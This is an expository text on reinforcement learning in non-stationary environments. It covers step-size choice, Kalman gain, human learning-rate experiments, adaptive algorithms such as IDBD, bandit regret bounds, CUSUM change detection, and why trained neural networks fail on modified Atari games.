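The first condition makes the steps large enough in total to correct any error in the initial estimate. The second eventually makes them small enough for the effect of noise to fade. The step sizes of 1/n used in averaging satisfy both conditions, while a constant step size satisfies only the first.

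The second condition forces the step sizes towards zero, which slows the response to any later change. After a change, each update leaves a fraction 1 − α of the gap between the estimate and the new payoff, so closing the same share of the gap takes more updates as α shrinks. Shrinking the steps more slowly only delays the problem. Step sizes of 1/n^0.6 also satisfy both conditions, and a learner using them would switch after 33 zeros in the example above. If the change came after a million good trials, the same learner would need about 2,000 zeros.

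The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover how quickly a learner recovers from a change. Such sequences often converge slowly or need a lot of tuning, so engineers seldom use them. Even in a stationary environment, a Q-learner's targets move as it learns, because its prediction error includes its own estimate of the next state's value.

### The best step size for a drifting payoff

If the payoff drifts, there is a best step size between these extremes. The Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, gives it for the drifting payoff of the first section, with drift variance v and noise variance s. Alongside its estimate, the filter keeps a variance w, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. In the form that Piray and Daw use, each reward leads to these updates:

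α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)
new w = (1 − α)(w + v).

Before the reward arrives, uncertainty has grown from w to w + v because the payoff may have changed. The step size is the share of the expected squared error that comes from this uncertainty; the rest comes from noise.

If the payoff never changes, v is 0, and a filter that starts with no prior information uses step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These step sizes give the sample average, so the averaging learner is ideal for a fixed payoff.

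When v is above zero, uncertainty eventually reaches a level at which each reward removes as much of it as drift adds. The step size then stays at a constant K, called the steady gain. At that point the second update gives w = Ks. Putting this into the first, and writing q for the ratio v/s, gives

K = (K + q) / (K + q + 1), or K² + qK − q = 0,

and the positive solution is

K = ( −q + √(q² + 4q) ) / 2.

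The optimal step size, K, increases with q, the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. A learner should therefore use a larger step size when the environment is more volatile and a smaller one when observations are noisier. The optimal step size is 0.1 when the noise variance is 90 times the drift variance, and 0.5 when it is twice the drift variance. When q is small, K is close to the square root of q.

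Unintuitively, the formula implies that traders should react less to each day's return when prices become more volatile, if the drift in the true average return stays the same. Suppose a share's daily price volatility is 1 percent and its true average return drifts by about 0.01 percentage points a day. Then q is 0.0001 and the best step size is about 0.01. If volatility doubles and the drift stays the same, the best step size falls to about 0.005, so the trader should react half as strongly to a return of a given size.

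The model assumes that payoffs change in many small movements, so a fixed step size works less well when the market switches between regimes. If the toy market flips about once every 1,000 days, the average payoff of holding jumps by 0.4 about once in every 500 days that follow a rise. Spread evenly over those days, the jumps have a variance of about 0.0003 a day, compared with a noise variance of 0.96, which suggests a step size of roughly 0.02. An agent with that step size still needs about 70 trading days to respond to a flip. It would do better with a tiny step size most of the time and a large one just after a flip.

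### How people adjust

A learner rarely knows v or s, so it has to infer their ratio from the outcomes. Psychologists, who usually call the step size the learning rate, have tested whether people can do this. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues had 18 people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better color was correct 80 percent of the time, but blue and green swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants went through the volatile phase first.

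The researchers fitted the update rule to each person's choices and found higher learning rates in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005). An ideal Bayesian learner, which estimated environmental volatility from the same outcomes, had similar learning rates in both phases. According to Behrens and colleagues' supplement, it also predicted 87 percent of participants' choices without any learning rate fitted to them. An update rule with 36 fitted learning rates, one for each person in each phase, predicted 86 percent. In a shorter version of the experiment inside a brain scanner, the difference in learning rates was only a trend.

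The experiment varied environmental volatility but could not vary noise independently, because the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome depends entirely on how often it is right. People who treated every surprise as a sign of change might therefore have produced the same result.

Piray and Daw's 2021 model estimates the drift variance v and the noise variance s together. It keeps many candidate pairs of v and s, applies the Kalman update under each, and gives more weight to the pairs that predicted the latest outcome well. In simulations with a drift variance of 0.5 or 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 or 3, its learning rate rose with drift variance and fell with noise variance. When the researchers removed its ability to estimate noise, the model treated the extra variation from noise as drift, so it learned faster as noise increased and the outcomes became less informative.

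The full model also reproduces an old finding about animals. They stop responding to a signal soon after the rewards end if it had always led to a reward, but persist for longer if it had done so only half the time, even though they received fewer rewards. The model infers more noise in the second case, so a missing reward is weaker evidence of a change. This explains why a history of noise should slow learning, but the model's fit to such results does not show that animals make the same calculation.

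Piray and Daw later tested people directly. In *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans* (Piray and Daw, 2024), 223 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a bird that they could not see. The bird drifted from trial to trial, and wind blew the bags off course. The researchers could measure the learning rate from the movements of the bucket, as the distance moved divided by the last prediction error, without having to infer it from choices. There were four blocks of trials, and the formula above gives the ideal step size for each:

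| | Noise variance 16 | Noise variance 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift variance 4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Drift variance 49 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

On average, people adjusted in the right directions, with higher learning rates when the bird moved more (t(222) = 5.6) and lower ones when the wind was stronger (t(222) = −6.4). But almost 30 percent raised their learning rate when the wind was stronger, and 35 percent lowered it when the bird moved more. Learning rates were generally higher than ideal, especially when the bird moved little, so people revised their estimates too much in response to the wind.

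In the preprint *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) repeated the bird task with 2,532 people and found the same average effects. They also found these effects in 723 people who did tasks with only two possible outcomes. In the larger group, 349 people met the researchers' criteria for treating noise as change while responding correctly to real change, and 315 met the criteria for the opposite mistake.

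This result is more encouraging about human learning than Pulcu and Browning's experiment, whose participants did not consistently learn more slowly from noisy outcomes. Their response to volatility also depended on noise. It was clear when noise was low but not statistically significant when noise was high. The instructions may explain part of the difference between the studies. Unlike traders, people in the bird task were told about the sources of variation before they started, so they knew to look for both the bird and the wind.

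Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, object to the method behind the original finding about volatility. They argue that a single learning rate fitted to a whole phase may be a poor guide to how people adapt, because learning rates are not constant. They conclude from a new experiment and a reanalysis of older data, including those of Behrens and colleagues, that the learning rate on each trial depends on the size of the prediction error. If so, the average rate might be higher in a volatile phase partly because errors are larger there, which would not require people to estimate how fast payoffs change. The bird task suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because stronger wind also made errors larger, yet people on average lowered their learning rates.

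### Algorithms that learn their own step size

A simple way to automate the adjustment is to base the step size on the size of recent errors. Ikwunne and colleagues describe a common version, the hybrid Pearce-Hall rule, named after two psychologists. If δₜ is the prediction error on trial t, the step size for the next trial is

αₜ₊₁ = ωαₜ + (1 − ω)|δₜ|,

where ω, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the step size changes. (The full rule also multiplies the step size by a constant, taken as 1 here.) After a sudden change in payoffs, errors become large, the step size rises, and the estimate catches up quickly.

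But noise also makes errors large. Suppose an action's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and this never changes. Whatever the current estimate, the average size of the error is 0.5, so the step size stays around 0.5 when it should shrink towards zero. If instead the reward has no noise and rises by 0.01 on every trial, the rule settles at an error of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, although a step size of 1 would track the reward almost perfectly. The rule therefore uses a step size five times larger for pure noise than for pure change. In a market, a rise in price volatility would make it react more strongly to each return even if average returns had not changed.

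Ikwunne and colleagues accept that in a noisy environment a learner should not scale its step size to its errors, and their models have settings that can make step size depend less on errors. But a learner then needs a way to tell how noisy its environment is.

A learner can use the order of the outcomes to tell drift from noise. The change from one outcome to the next has a variance of v + 2s, where v is the drift variance and s is the noise variance. A total of 132 could come from a drift variance of 4 and a noise variance of 64, where the best step size is 0.22, or from a drift variance of 100 and a noise variance of 16, where it is 0.88. Because noise does not carry over to the next trial, a large upward move that comes from noise tends to reverse, while one that comes from drift does not. The covariance between one change and the next is −s, so a learner with enough data can recover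 both variances.

IDBD, an algorithm that Richard Sutton published in 1992, uses the order of errors without estimating either variance. For a single payoff, with estimate A and prediction error δ, it makes four updates after each reward:

β ← β + θδh
α ← e^β
A ← A + αδ
h ← (1 − α)h + αδ.

The quantity h is a fading record of recent corrections to the estimate. If the new error has the same sign as h, the estimate has been moving in the right direction but too slowly, and the step size rises. If the signs differ, the estimate has probably overshot, and the step size falls. In the drifting-payoff model, a learner whose step size equals K makes errors uncorrelated with its earlier ones, so the increases and decreases cancel out on average.

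An agent with many inputs can give each its own step size. People seem to do something similar with wins and losses. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, participants learned faster from whichever was volatile. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that IDBD kept large step sizes for inputs whose true effect kept flipping and reduced them for inputs whose effect was constant. IDBD also tracked the best step size in a simple noisy problem. The paper contrasts IDBD with RMSProp and Adam, which are widely used to train neural networks. Those methods rescale their updates by a fixed heuristic and do not adjust step sizes to reduce the prediction error.

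*TIDBD* (2018) extended the algorithm to temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. The extended version did better than tuned constant step sizes, even on stationary problems.

IDBD can still respond to noise as if it were change, because noise sometimes produces several errors in the same direction. How strongly it reacts depends on θ, the "meta step size", which someone still has to choose. Suppose θ is 0.01, the step size is 0.1, and the estimate and h are both 0. Two outcomes of 1 in a row add only 0.0009 to β, which barely changes the step size. Two outcomes of 100 in a row add 9, which multiplies the step size by about 8,000. Outcomes 100 times larger have 10,000 times the effect on β, so a value of θ that works in a quiet market may be far too large in a turbulent one.

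*Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) discusses this instability and Sutton's remedy, which is to limit each change in β to ±2 and to set a maximum step size. With the first limit, the two outcomes of 100 raise the step size to 0.74 and the estimate to about 77. If they were noise around an average of 0, a constant step size of 0.1 would have given a much better estimate, 19. A lower maximum would reduce this error but also slow the learner down when two such outcomes were the start of a new regime.

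## Noticing that the environment has changed, and relearning

A learner can correct an estimate only when it receives a reward to learn from. If the rewards for its usual action fall, its estimate falls as it receives them. But if the rewards rise for an action it has stopped taking, the rewards it receives stay the same, and it may keep the outdated estimate indefinitely.

### Two mazes

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate both cases in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university course sheet, reproduces some of the relevant pages. In their example, an agent walks through a grid from a start square to a goal and earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives. It uses Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also stores the most recent reward and next state for each state and action. After every real step, the agent replays some of these stored steps and updates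 its table as if they had just happened, which Sutton and Barto call planning.

The documentation of IntroRL, a software project that repeats the textbook's experiments, describes the blocking maze, where the shortest route closes after 1,000 steps and a longer one opens elsewhere. The agent walks into the new barrier and stops earning rewards. Its estimates for the old route fall, and after some wandering it finds the other opening.

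In the shortcut maze, a shorter route opens after 3,000 steps and the old route stays open. The Dyna-Q agent never switched to the shortcut in the 3,000 steps that followed. Its model still had a barrier there, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to walk that way and find the gap.

Occasional random actions don't solve this. Under the common ε-greedy rule, an agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With ε at 0.1 and four directions, it takes any particular non-preferred step with probability 0.025. If reaching the gap required five such steps in a row, about one attempt in 100 million would succeed. An agent can reach the gap less directly, but Sutton and Barto also consider it very unlikely to discover the shortcut through random actions.

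Their remedy, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus for actions that the agent has not tried recently. When it plans, it treats a remembered reward r as

r + κ√τ,

where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and κ is a small constant. Planning also passes the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent can set out on a whole sequence of steps towards a neglected part of the maze. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. It also did better in the blocking maze, and in the replication *blocking maze planning* it got round the barrier sooner with 0, 5 or 50 planning steps. The bonus has a cost, though. Before the shortcut opened, Dyna-Q+'s lead over Dyna-Q narrowed slightly, presumably because it kept retesting dead ends in a maze that had not changed.

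### What rare exploration costs

Suppose an agent has ten actions and explores on 1 percent of its steps, so it tries each non-preferred action about once in 1,000 steps. Its usual action gives a reward of 0.6. It correctly values another action at 0, but that action then starts to give 1 every time. With a step size of 0.1, the agent must try the improved action nine times before its estimate passes 0.6. This takes about 9,000 steps, during which the agent misses about 3,600 in reward. In the previous section, a learner with the same step size needed only five steps to abandon an action whose reward had fallen from 1 to 0, and it lost 3 in reward.

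Exploring more often shortens the wait, but the agent pays for it all the time, including when nothing has changed. Let e be the fraction of steps on which the agent tests the other action, and let each test cost c while that action is still worse. After a change, the agent needs m tests to notice and loses d per step until it does. If the environment changes once in N steps, the average loss per step is roughly

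ce + md/(eN),

which is smallest when e = √(md/(cN)). In the example, c is 0.6, d is 0.4 and m is 9. If a change comes once in 10,000 steps, the agent should test the action on about 2.4 percent of steps, and it loses about 290 over that time. At the original rate of one test in 1,000 steps, it loses about 3,600. If changes are 100 times rarer, it should test one tenth as often.

Traders can avoid part of this problem because they can see prices without trading. A small trader holding cash can calculate what holding an asset would have earned. But some results depend on the trader's own orders. A market maker quotes prices to buy and to sell and earns the gap between them. It has to quote a narrower gap to find out how many more customers that gap would attract.

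### Dynamic regret

Researchers usually study these costs in a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. The agent chooses among K actions at each step and sees only the reward of the action it chose. Unlike in a maze, its choice does not affect the situation it faces next. If μₜ(i) is the average reward of action i at time t, Aₜ is the action that the agent takes, and μₜ∗ is the highest average reward available at that moment, the agent's dynamic regret over T steps is the expected value of

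(μ₁∗ − μ₁(A₁)) + (μ₂∗ − μ₂(A₂)) + … + (μ_T∗ − μ_T(A_T)).

It is the reward lost compared with an agent that always knows which action is best at present.

An older standard compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight, which can make a poor performance look good. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0, and they swap after 500 of 1,000 steps. Each action then yields a total reward of 500, so an agent that never switches has no regret by the older standard, but its dynamic regret is 500. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) points out that the gap between the two standards can grow in proportion to the number of steps. A guarantee under the older standard therefore doesn't measure how well the agent follows change.

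### Why very low regret in a fixed environment is dangerous

A good algorithm for a stationary bandit soon stops spending much on exploration. UCB-1, a standard one, always takes the action with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus,

B√(ξ log t / N),

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action, B is the largest possible reward and ξ is a constant. The bonus shrinks with every try and grows very slowly with time. As a result, UCB-1 tries inferior actions a number of times proportional to log T, and its regret grows at the same slow rate.

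Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that an agent with low regret in an unchanging environment must do badly in some changing environment. The argument is simplest without randomness. Suppose that in an unchanging environment the agent tries an inferior action n times in T steps and loses c each time, for a regret of R = cn. If we divide the T steps into 2n equal blocks, at least n of them contain no try of the inferior action.

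Now make that action the best one, by a margin δ, during just one of the blocks without a try. The agent receives exactly the same rewards as before, so it behaves in the same way and misses the whole block. It loses

δT/(2n) = δcT/(2R).

For instance, an agent that tries the inferior action 10 times in 10,000 steps, losing 0.2 in reward each time, has a regret of only 2 if nothing changes. But that action can become 0.4 better than the other one for a block of 500 steps without the agent noticing, which adds 200 to its regret.

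When rewards are random, even an agent that tries the action during the block may fail to recognise the improvement. Garivier and Moulines therefore measure how much the distribution of the action's rewards changes. They show that an agent that tries the action only a few times in an average block behaves almost as if the rewards had not changed. Their lower bound on regret in the changing environment has the same form, CT/R, where C is a constant that depends on the payoffs.

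An agent can't keep its regret small both in a fixed environment and in one that changes. The product of the two regrets is at least CT, where C is a constant and T is the number of steps, so at least one of them must be √(CT) or more. Leaving constants aside, an agent can keep both near 1,000 over a million steps. If its regret in a fixed environment is only about 14, the logarithm of a million, it risks a regret of about 72,000 when the environment changes. The environment in the proof changes only twice, at the start and end of a block of steps.

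### Many small changes

Besbes and colleagues limit the total amount of change and let the number of changes vary. At each step they take the largest movement in any action's average reward. The sum of these movements over T steps may not exceed a budget V. The agent's worst-case regret is then at least a constant times

(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

The proof divides time into blocks of length Δ. In each block, one action chosen at random has an average reward of 1/2 + ε, while the others average 1/2. Nothing the agent learned in earlier blocks helps it find the new best action. To detect an advantage of ε against the noise, it needs about 1/ε² observations. If ε is about 1/√Δ, the block ends before the agent can reliably identify the best action, and it loses about Δ × ε = √Δ in reward per block.

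Shorter blocks increase the total loss, but they also use more of the budget, because there are more changes and each is larger. There are T/Δ blocks with a change of 1/√Δ each, so the shortest blocks the budget allows have a length of about (T/V)^(2/3). A million steps and a budget of 1 allow 100 blocks of 10,000 steps, with an advantage of 0.01. The agent loses about 100 in each block, or 10,000 altogether. If the same budget were used for one or two large jumps, a suitable algorithm would lose on the order of √T, or 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

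If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and no algorithm catches up with the environment however long it runs.

### Windows, discounts and restarts

An agent can keep up with change by deliberately forgetting. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, works like this at each step:

1. It discards every action and reward older than the last τ steps.
2. It averages each action's remaining rewards.
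3. It adds a bonus based on how often it tried the action within the window.
4. It takes the action with the highest total.

The window removes outdated rewards and also makes the agent explore. As old tries of a neglected action drop out of the window, its bonus rises until the agent tests it again. UCB-1 counts every past try, so it tests neglected actions less and less often.

Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of past rewards and tries by a number γ just below 1 at every step, so they fade gradually, as they do with a constant step size. It needs only two running totals per action, while a window requires the agent to store every step inside it. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives a window length of K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3) for K actions, T steps and a change budget of V. With two actions, a million steps and a budget of 1, the agent would have to store about 12,600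 past steps.

Garivier and Moulines also calculate how long the memory should be when rewards change abruptly a known number of times, Υ, over T steps. The best window is proportional to √(T log T / Υ), and regret then grows as √(ΥT log T), close to the lower bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, 10,000 steps and two changes, their formula gives a window of about 430 steps.

A simulation of 10,000 steps compared several algorithms on a choice among three actions. The first action gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 throughout, and the second with probability 0.3. The third had a probability of 0.4, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it rose to 0.9. UCB-1 switched to the third action very quickly, because it had tried that action too few times to rule it out. After step 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the first. After 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, it takes another 8,000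 averaging 0.4 to bring the overall average down to the first action's 0.5, and only 5,000 steps remained. The exploration bonus shortens the wait somewhat. The windowed and discounted versions wasted much less time.

In this simulation, UCB-1 found the improvement easily, and its main problem was averaging over too much history. The lower bound would have been more relevant if the improvement had come much later, when UCB-1 was exploring less. The comparison also favors the adaptive methods, because the researchers tuned them with knowledge of the horizon and the number of changes.

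Restarts are the simplest method. Rexp3, by Besbes and colleagues, runs an existing algorithm, Exp3, for a fixed number of steps, then erases everything it has learned and starts it again. Exp3 gives each action a weight and chooses at random, mostly in proportion to the weights, but with a minimum probability for every action. When an action yields a reward, its weight rises, and it rises more if the action was unlikely to be chosen, to compensate for being tried less often. With two actions, 5,000 steps and a budget of 3, the formula gives a restart every 157 steps. Rexp3's regret matches the lower bound except for a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of actions.

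Besbes and colleagues tested this with two actions whose average rewards rose and fell in opposite waves, over horizons of 3,000 to 40,000 steps, with 20,000 repetitions. They let the budget grow as 3T^β. In theory, regret then grows as T^((2+β)/3).

| β | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An exponent of 0.70 means that doubling the horizon multiplies regret by about 1.6. Besbes and colleagues take the results as support for the theory, and the exponents rise with β as predicted. But every measured exponent is higher than predicted, and at β = 0.9 the agent lost as much per step over long horizons as over short ones. The theory describes growth over very long horizons and may underestimate how fast regret grows over 40,000 steps, which is about 160 years of daily trading.

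An agent that restarts its learning has to relearn old conditions when they return, a weakness that Padakandla and colleagues also criticise in Q-learning. Their method, Context Q-learning, keeps a separate table of values for each setting and uses a change-point test to decide when to switch tables. However, it chooses the next table by assuming that the pattern of changes is known. That may be reasonable in traffic control, where evening follows the afternoon rush, but traders rarely know which regime comes next.

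### Testing for a change

A change-point test lets the agent keep all its evidence until there are signs that something has changed. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, build on a classic test called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". At each step, the agent compares how probable its latest observation is under the new regime and under the old one:

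Lₜ = log [ p_new(observation) / p_old(observation) ]
Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Lₜ).

The score W starts at 0. While the old regime lasts, L is negative on average and W stays near 0. After the change, L is positive on average and W climbs. The agent declares a change when W passes a threshold h.

In the toy market, where the flip lowers the chance of a repeated move from 0.6 to 0.4, each reversal adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to the score and each repeat subtracts the same amount. So the trader can add one point for each reversal, subtract one for each repeat, and never let the score go below zero. The table gives the average results for four thresholds, measured in points, starting from a score of zero when the market flips.

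| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 days | 16 days |
| 10 | 800 days | 40 days |
| 15 | about 6,500 days | 65 days |
| 20 | about 50,000 days | 90 days |

Each increase of five points adds about 25 days to the delay but makes false alarms at least seven times rarer.

The right policy earns 0.1 a day and the wrong one loses 0.1, so a delay of 40 days reduces total reward by about 8. A false alarm reduces it by about as much, because the trader then follows the wrong policy until the test detects a change back. If the market flips about once in 1,000 days, a threshold of 15 does best of the four. A threshold of 5 produces about 11 false alarms between flips, and with a threshold of 20 the test takes longer than necessary to detect each real change.

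Alegre and colleagues cite two results that hold more generally. If the agent wants at most one false alarm in 1/a steps on average, it can set h to |log a|. The worst-case average delay is then approximately

|log a| / D,

where D is the average of L after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. When false alarms are rare, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a much shorter worst-case delay. The threshold is cautious, however. For one false alarm in 1,000 days, it calls for 18 points in the toy market, which actually produces one in about 22,000 days and a delay of 80. A threshold of 11 points would meet the target with a delay of 45.

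Gradual changes are harder to detect than abrupt ones because they begin with small shifts, and the formula gives a longer delay for a smaller shift. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and their average shifts by d, then D is d²/(2σ²), so halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. With σ at 1 and at most one false alarm in 1,000 steps, the test takes about 86 steps to detect a shift of 0.4 and about 1,400 to detect a shift of 0.1. If the agent loses reward equal to the shift on each step, it loses about 35 in total before detecting the larger shift and about 140 before detecting the smaller one. The lower bound of Besbes and colleagues relies on the same difficulty, since each of its changes is too small to detect before the next one occurs.

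This form of CUSUM requires the agent to know the distributions of both regimes, but an agent that meets a regime for the first time has no p_new to compare with p_old. Alegre and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a model of each regime as it goes. It adds a model when none of the existing ones fits and reuses a stored policy when an old regime returns. This makes the method more practical, but the delay formula strictly applies only when the models are correct.

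In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) check past data for changes in the environment before an agent learns from it. They test whether the optimal value function Q∗ has changed, because a change in the environment that leaves Q∗ the same does not affect which action is best. For each of several candidate dates, they compare estimates of Q∗ from before and after, and use simulated random variation to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. The agent then learns only from data after the most recent change. The test can detect abrupt and gradual changes.

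Li and colleagues applied their method to a 2018 study of medical interns in the United States, who sometimes received phone messages encouraging them to be active. Messages might help at first and then become a nuisance, so a policy fitted to the whole study could be wrong by the end. The researchers estimate that allowing for change would add about 100 steps per person per day in some medical specialties. They estimated this small gain from existing data, without trying the new policy on interns.

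### Recomputing values after one local change

An agent that knows exactly what changed still has to work out what to do differently. A change in one state can affect the value of every state that leads to it. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study how much computation the agent needs to adjust in a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and H steps from start to finish.

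They allow only the smallest possible change. For one action in one state, some probability moves from one next state to another. They prove that, over a long sequence of such changes, an algorithm that keeps even an approximate value for the starting state needs an average time per change of almost

S × A × H

in the worst case. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, changing two numbers can require about a billion operations. Any much faster algorithm must sometimes fail to distinguish a problem whose best policy earns at least H/4 from one in which no policy ever earns more than H/100.

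The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is widely accepted but unproven. The hypothesis concerns the problem of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. It holds that, as k grows, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

Under this hypothesis, there is also no way to check whether any set in one list of n sets lies entirely inside a set in another list that is much faster than comparing all n² pairs. Papadimitriou and Peng turn this task into a decision process. The agent chooses a set from the second list and lands on a random element of it, which leads to a reward only if it also belongs to the current set from the first list. The value of the starting state therefore depends on the largest overlap between the current set and any set in the second list. A few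 local changes are enough to replace the current set with the next one. If an algorithm could update the value quickly after each change, it could check all the pairs in far fewer than n² steps, which would contradict the hypothesis.

This favours restarting. Solving the whole problem again takes about S × A × H operations, at least when each action has only a few possible next states, so an agent that tries to repair its old values instead may save almost nothing. Papadimitriou and Peng suggest exploring further after each change and starting from scratch once that stops helping. Several methods already restart when enough change has accumulated. One of them, which Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published in 2021, works even when the amount of change isn't known in advance.

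But the theorem is about computing time, and it assumes the algorithm is told each new probability rather than having to estimate it from data. It therefore gives an agent a reason to recalculate its values, but not to discard data about parts of the environment that have not changed. A trader with few observations and fast computers is usually limited more by data than by computing time.

Adding a new action is much easier than changing an old one. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm whose average time per added action depends on H and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of states. An extra option can never make the best policy worse, so values only rise. The algorithm can therefore update a state only when its value has risen noticeably, which can happen only a limited number of times. When an exchange lists a new contract, the trader may find it hard to learn what the contract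 pays but easy to add that knowledge to an existing table.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that typical changes take a lot of computation to handle. Many real changes affect only a few nearby states, and an agent may be able to update the values of those states quickly. The theorem also does not cover agents that store their values in a neural network or another approximation instead of a table, though Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that a similar result holds there.

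### How long to train between changes

More training on past experience can help an agent relearn, but it can also keep the agent from noticing a change. In a fixed maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent without planning, which here means training on remembered experience, took about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance. With five planning steps per real step it took about five trips, and with 50 it took three. After the blocking maze changes, planning speeds up relearning once the agent has found the new opening. In the shortcut maze, extra planning only strengthens the agent's preference for the old route.

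For an agent that retrains on recent data, the amount of data usually matters more than how often it retrains. The share in the previous section has a daily price volatility of 1 percent and a true average return that drifts by about 0.01 percentage points a day. If the trader estimates the average return from the last n days, noise adds 1/n to the variance of the error, and drift adds about 0.0001n/3. The sum is smallest, at about 0.0116, when n is about 173 days. A window of 10 days makes it nearly nine times as large. Waiting a month before retraining increases the variance by 0.0001 per trading day, or about 18 percent in total. If the drift variance were 100 times larger, the best window would be 17 days, and a month's wait would nearly triple the variance of the error.

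Even with the best window, the typical error is about 0.11 percentage points a day, which is more than most shares earn on an average day. Retraining more often can't remove this error, because most of it comes from having too few relevant observations.

When regimes change abruptly, relearning is worthwhile only if they last long enough. In the toy market, suppose each regime lasts N days and the trader needs D days to detect a flip. The trader loses 0.1 a day during the delay and earns 0.1 a day afterwards, for a total of

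0.1(N − D) − 0.1D = 0.1(N − 2D).

Leaving false alarms aside, a trader who needs 40 days to detect a flip makes money only if regimes last more than 80 days. If they are shorter, the trader is better off in cash.

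## Why trained neural networks fail to adapt

The learners in the last two sections kept a separate estimate for each action or state. That is impossible when the state is a screen of pixels or a long list of prices, so most modern agents use a neural network to compute estimates or actions from the state.

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total on. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit, passes on the total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

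Networks fail to adapt in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, a network may have learned to rely on a cue that pointed to the right action only in its training environment. If the network no longer learns, it keeps following the cue after the cue stops being reliable. Second, a network that is still learning may have become hard to change, so it learns new conditions less well than an untrained network would. More training can correct the first problem but may do little for the second.

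### An agent that watched the wrong paddle

Pong is a table tennis video game for the Atari 2600. The final score margin ranges from −21, a total defeat, to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle usually stays close to the ball's height.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues changed the game Pong so that the opponent's paddle stayed still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This doesn't make the game harder, because the opponent's paddle can't affect the ball then. But an agent trained with PPO, a common algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. It had been using the opponent's paddle to judge the height of the ball.

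The usual ways of inspecting a network would not have revealed this. Maps of the pixels that influence the agent's choices highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent follows everything relevant. The reward doesn't discourage relying on the paddle either, since an agent that follows the paddle in normal play can earn about as much as one that follows the ball.

A small example shows how training can favour one of two equally good cues. Suppose a unit receives two inputs, z and 3z, and has to output z. Both inputs carry the same information, but the second is three times as large. If both weights start at zero, every gradient step changes the second weight three times as much as the first. Training ends with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, since

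0.1 × z + 0.3 × 3z = z.

The larger input now supplies 90 percent of the output. If it later stops changing, the output changes by only a tenth as much as z, even though the first input still gives z exactly.

### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml and colleagues made more than 200 such variations of 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory, and called the collection HackAtari. Most of the changes should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so if agents do worse after one of them, added difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

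The researchers tested six algorithms on up to 17 games. Four (DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN) estimate the values of actions, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and did not learn during the test. For comparison, 128 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version for 15.

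| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent's paddle held still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, enemies and coconuts removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
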